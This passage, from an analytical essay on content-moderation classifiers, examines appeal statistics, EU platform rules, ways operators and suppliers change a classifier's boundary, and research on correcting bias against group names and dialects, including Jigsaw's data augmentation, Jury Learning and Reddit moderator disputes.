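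Both articles concern individual decisions. A platform that loses has to reconsider one post or account, but neither article requires it to retrain the classifier. It could comply fully by restoring each contested post while continuing to remove new ones of the same kind.

### Why reversals don't measure errors

The share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals and who reviews, so it can differ from the error rate. Suppose the newspaper removes 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them wrongly. The error rate among removals is 10%, but the share of appeals that succeed could be higher or lower.

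| | Wrongful removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Successful appeals | 70 | 10 | 80 |

The true error rate is 10%, but 42% of appeals succeed because people whose comments the policy allowed are more likely to appeal. The newspaper reverses only 0.8% of all its removals. If a simpler form raised the number of wronged readers who appeal from 100 to 500, and reviewers decided as before, the success rate would rise to 61% with the same classifier. If the newspaper let the classifier decide the appeals, the success rate would fall to zero.

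Users won 98% of their appeals over the Colombian cartoon, which is strong evidence that it didn't belong in the bank. The figure doesn't show anything about Meta's other removals, or even how many copies of the cartoon the software deleted. The Board knew how many, but Meta barred it from publishing the number.

The success rate of appeals in Repro Uncensored's cases is unclear. Infobae reports that 296 of the cases involved an appeal and that the group has a documented reply in only 98. Some of those replies may be refusals, and nobody knows how many came from a person.

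Meta's estimate of its wrongful removals as a share of all content doesn't depend on who appeals, but it obscures sudden changes. Meta reports, for example, that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

### When the classifier blocks a prompt

Suppose an islander asks a chatbot how to answer "Morning, you thieving gull", and a classifier blocks the question. The quickest way for her to get an answer is to reword the question or try another chatbot, and she has no removed post for the company to restore. If the new wording works, she has avoided the block without contesting it, and the next islander who asks the original question will be blocked too.

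If the chatbot belongs to a small developer that uses OpenAI's moderation service, she can complain to the developer. The developer can let her question through by raising its threshold, but it can't correct the score. When an AI company runs its own filter, as Anthropic does with the classifiers that cut off Claude's answers, only that company can change the threshold or correct the score.

European law gives her less help than it gives a Facebook user. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and share it with the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description, and the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine. She can rely on Article 12, which also covers search engines and requires a point of contact for users. Under the text given in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*,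 users must be able to choose a way to communicate that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. She could therefore insist on reaching a person at OpenAI, but Article 12 doesn't require that person to reconsider the block or explain it.

Few people would bother to appeal one blocked question. For an islander whose ordinary greetings keep triggering the filter, complaining would be worthwhile only if it changed how the classifier treats her dialect, and getting her latest question answered wouldn't do that.

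## Who can change the boundary, and by what means?

Suppose the newspaper decides, after the reader wins her appeal, that its classifier should stop blocking harmless comments about Jewish people. Her comment about her grandmother scored 0.84, and the threshold is 0.80. The editors could raise the threshold to 0.85, but then they would also publish every other comment scoring between 0.80 and 0.85, including some abuse. They could write an exception for any comment with the word "Jewish", but that would also let through antisemitic comments containing the word. An exception for her exact sentence would be safe, but it wouldn't help anyone else.

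The other methods depend on who controls the model. If the newspaper rents its classifier, only the supplier can add training examples or retrain it. If the classifier's prompt includes a policy, the editors can add a sentence to it themselves. They can also switch suppliers, which moves the whole boundary at once.

| Method | Who controls it | Precision | What else may change | Whether users hear of it |
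|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Whoever acts on the scores | Low | Every item scoring between the old and new thresholds | Sometimes: Meta announced its change in 2025 |
| Listing exceptions | Whoever acts on the scores | High for exact words or copies | Abuse that uses the same words gets through | Usually only if the operator publishes its filters |
| Adding or relabelling examples | Whoever holds the training data | Medium | Verdicts on anything that resembles the examples | Usually only if the developer publishes its work |
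| Retraining | Whoever holds the model and the data | Low | Potentially any verdict, partly by chance | Not reliably: Jigsaw left some updates unannounced |
| Rewriting the supplied policy | Whoever writes the prompt | High on paper, uncertain in effect | Verdicts on related content | Usually only if the operator publishes the prompt |
| Replacing the model | The operator, from what suppliers offer | Very low | The whole boundary | Usually only if the operator says so |

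Chance and Chang class Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as systems that an operator can't steer by rewriting a policy, so an operator who finds a fault in either one may have to replace it with a system that has faults of its own. The systems they tested differed so much that, in their view, what happens to a reclaimed slur depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which supplier it chooses.

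### Jigsaw's 4,620 examples

Jigsaw's attempt to stop its classifier from treating the names of groups as toxic is an unusually well-documented change to the boundary. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments, about 640 of its comments contained "gay", and about 370 of those (58%) were toxic.

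The team wanted to bring that share down to the average for the whole dataset. For "gay" alone, this would take roughly 3,200 new harmless examples, so one restored comment makes very little difference. The team took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless, which they confirmed for 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they balanced short and long texts separately. They added 4,620 passages containing the terms with the most skewed examples.

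They then trained three versions of the model, ten times each. One used the original comments, one added the chosen passages, and one added 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia, in case any extra data would have helped. They tested all three on 77,000 template sentences. If FPR is the false-positive rate on all these sentences and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences with the term t, their measure of uneven treatment is

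Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

added up over the terms. A model that treated every term alike would score 0. The original model scored 74.13, the one with random passages 77.72, and the corrected one 52.94, which is 29% lower than the original. A single model tested on 50 terms couldn't reach such totals, so they presumably combine the ten training runs. In that case, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to just under 11. The model's general ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones hardly changed.

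Jigsaw later used the same technique in Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth. For each word, the table gives the chance that a harmless template sentence containing it scores lower for toxicity than a toxic sentence without it. A perfect model would get 1, and guessing would get 0.50.

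| Word | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first version ranked a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence more often than not, so no threshold could have separated the two kinds. The sixth version mostly ranked them correctly, though it still misranked sentences containing "gay" about one time in six.

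The scores improved less on real comments. Borkan and colleagues tested both versions on comments from online forums, labeled with the groups each comment mentioned. Among comments of fewer than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its effort, the scores improved for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples. Across comments of all lengths, the scores changed little, although the bias had also been smaller to begin with.

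For a few words, the bias grew slightly. A harmless sentence with "queer" received a higher toxicity score than a random harmless sentence without it 78% of the time in the first version and 88% in the sixth. For "black", the figure rose from 76% to 82%. These increases were too small to make many harmless sentences score higher than toxic ones, and other changes between the two versions may have caused them.

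### What else a correction changes

Later research found larger side effects. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained a classifier to rely less on swearwords. It flagged 44% of harmless tweets with swearwords, down from 65%, but it also flagged 14.0% of harmless tweets that named a minority, up from 10.2%. Its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Someone who had asked only for more tolerance of swearing would also have caused the classifier to wrongly flag more tweets about minorities.

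Changing the training data caused less damage. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest-to-classify third of the tweets, accuracy held steady and false positives on minority mentions fell to 6.3%. No method was best for every kind of error, though, and bias against African American English was especially hard to reduce. Relabelling worked better for that bias. They had GPT-3 translate tweets from the dialect into white-associated English, then changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier rated the translation harmless. They describe this as a proof of concept, since it relies on machine translations and another classifier's ratings.

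Another common remedy is to train on pairs of texts that differ by a small edit, so that the model learns which words make a text hateful. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that this can make models give more weight to the names of groups and so wrongly flag more harmless posts that mention those groups. Some of these posts may be from people reporting abuse they have suffered.

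The evidence is mixed on whether reducing bias lowers accuracy. *TIDE* (2023) repeated Jigsaw's experiment with a much wider range of terms, which made the model treat groups more equally but lowered its overall performance. Adding versions of the same texts with different group names gave the best results on both measures. In *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (2022), bias and accuracy tended to rise together during training, though the finished models could be both less biased and more accurate.

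Jigsaw's method also depended on people to list the terms. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) removes the need for a list by training the model not to concentrate on any small set of words, and it also reports fewer missed cases of hate. But without a list, it is harder to tell which errors the developer meant to correct.

Perspective still had a problem with "gay" in 2021. When Welbl and colleagues used it to score texts from an ordinary language model, the word appeared in 4.1% of the texts that scored above 0.5, but in only 0.7% of all the texts. One of the researchers read 50 continuations to estimate how many were false positives and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

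### Amending a clause instead

Jigsaw's aim fits in one sentence: "Naming a group is not in itself toxic." If a company added that sentence to a written policy, people could argue about the wording beforehand, look up when it took effect, and cite it in an appeal. If the sentence worked badly, the company could delete it without changing the rest of the policy.

None of the 4,620 passages states the sentence, and they read as ordinary encyclopedia text. To undo the amendment, Jigsaw would have to go back to an older model and lose every later improvement, or retrain without the passages, which could change unrelated verdicts by chance.

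Jigsaw could test its amendment on thousands of sentences, compare it with a control and publish the results. Few legislatures can do that with a clause before they pass it. A clause may also have only a crude effect on a classifier. ShieldGemma's scores, for example, fell for both reclaimed and abusive slurs. An operator would do better to publish both the clause and the test results, so that users know what the operator intended and how closely the classifier's results match.

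### How moderators settle a disputed case

People also change what a rule means in practice when they disagree about how to apply it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreements in 24 Reddit communities whose volunteer moderators publish their logs. The logs record 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots over five years. About one in seven of these actions belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators made opposite decisions about the same content.

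In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics searched for "tren". The paper also reports that disputes among people alone account for 54% of the disputed actions. Both figures can be right only if those disputes involved many more actions each than the others.

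When one person reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served as a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues infer that experienced moderators correct newer ones, and they suggest that disputes help a team establish precedents and agree on standards. That is plausible, but the logs don't record whether anyone followed an earlier decision because of a dispute. The communities were also mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs.

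A new moderator who sees a colleague restore the comment about "entrenched" can work out the reason and apply it to other words. The filter will catch the same word again unless somebody edits the filter, and a trained classifier doesn't learn from a reversal until somebody retrains it. The operator could give a reversal some of the force of a precedent by recording it with its date and reason, and by releasing a new version of the classifier only if it classifies that case and several variations correctly. *Case as Judge* goes further by having the system look up past cases directly. With either method, people could point to an old case and argue that the operator should overrule it.

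Both methods need reasons, which moderators often don't record. Only 16% of the 3.7 million comments in the Reddit logs had an interpretable reason. Language models couldn't easily fill the gap. Alipour and colleagues gave six of them each community's rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. Where human moderators had disagreed, the best model did little better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but they would be working from the same text that left the moderators divided.

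### Choosing whose judgments count

Developers usually train a classifier on the majority's label, so a minority's judgments are lost before training starts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that operators choose whose judgments the classifier follows. Its model learns from each annotator's individual ratings and details such as race, gender and politics, then predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The operator specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, and the system draws 100 juries that fit and combines their predicted ratings. A combined rating of 1 or more counts as toxic.

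Suppose mainlanders would rate "Morning, you thieving gull" at 1.4 on average and islanders would rate it at 0. A jury of 12 mainlanders would find the greeting toxic. If islanders replace three of them, the average is 9 × 1.4 / 12 = 1.05, and the greeting still counts as toxic. If islanders replace four, the average is 8 × 1.4 / 12 = 0.93, and the greeting is allowed. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that reverses a verdict, so an islander could learn that the result depended on one seat, which she could not learn from a conventional classifier.

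Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the training data did, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, they changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that had also divided the annotators. The model behind the juries also predicted individual annotators' ratings much better than the standard classifier did. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 points to 0.65. Nobody used the juries to moderate a real community, so the trial doesn't show whether users would accept the verdicts.

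The comparison with a jury is also loose. The jurors never meet, argue or hear from the person who wrote the comment, and most of them have never seen it. The operator alone picks them, while in an American court both sides can challenge the choice of jurors. Gordon and colleagues admit that an operator could fill a jury with racists, or blame the jury for a decision while avoiding a clear policy. They want operators to publish the make-up of their juries and remain accountable for the results. Even a well-meaning operator can't put islanders on a jury if nobody recruited any as annotators.

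### Community labels and shared tools

A community could also control the labels itself. Chance and Chang recommend that communities write policy and that people decide cases that depend on who is speaking. This would add knowledge of reclaimed slurs that developers usually lack, but somebody would still have to decide who represents the community. In the IYKYK study, members of the same community often disagreed.

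Local control makes a content rule easier to change, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to change it. Reddit's moderators already run many of their own filters, with uneven results. Some political communities remove any comment containing the word "idiot", even when the writer is referring to himself, and their moderators rarely reverse these removals.

In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues propose that researchers build and govern their own tools for measuring toxicity and similar concepts, and they set out ten requirements.

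| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A recorded, citable version behind every result |
| Validity | A stated concept and the limits of its use |
| Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and the conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate test results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source code, free of any supplier and of the systems it evaluates |
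| Transparency | Weights, training data and annotation rules open to audit |
| Legitimacy | Definitions made with affected communities, with disagreements preserved |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits and a published response to each finding |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder |

Recorded versions and published responses to audits would most help someone who wants to change a boundary. She could show when an error appeared, ask for a correction and check whether it worked. According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. For instance, OpenAI offers its moderation service as "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name may change.

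Parts of the proposal already work elsewhere. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains a widely used program for testing language models. Contributors who change one of its tests in a way that affects results raise the test's version number and record the date and the change. Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for building tests, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Neither project is a toxicity classifier, and Hartmann and colleagues haven't tested their requirements on a working system or estimated the cost.

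Some of the requirements also put people's privacy at risk. Information about speakers could be used for surveillance, and published details about annotators could identify them. The requirements are also meant for research tools, so a platform could meet all ten in its research and still run a secret filter on its users' posts.

### The case for leaving control with the operator

An operator may have to act within hours. If a new slur spreads on a Saturday night, a committee that meets on Tuesday will be too late. The operator also sees attacks on its system that outsiders don't. If the filter misses a threat and somebody is hurt, the victim will blame the company that ran the filter, and the company can reasonably object to being liable for a boundary that others drew. Gordon and colleagues also hold that responsibility should stay with the organisation that uses the classifier.

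These are good reasons to let operators make emergency changes alone, but weaker reasons to let them keep those changes indefinitely without telling anyone. An operator could lower a threshold at once, record the date and the reason, and set the change to expire on a particular day unless somebody reviews and renews it. It could publish the record later if immediate disclosure would help attackers. Correcting a dialect error that has lasted for years is much less urgent, so there is time to ask the people who speak the dialect.

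Liability also doesn't always fall on whoever controls the model. The newspaper may be liable for the comments it publishes, but it can't correct the scores of a classifier it rents. If control should follow liability, the supplier ought to give the newspaper notice of updates, the option to keep an older version, and a way to get errors corrected.
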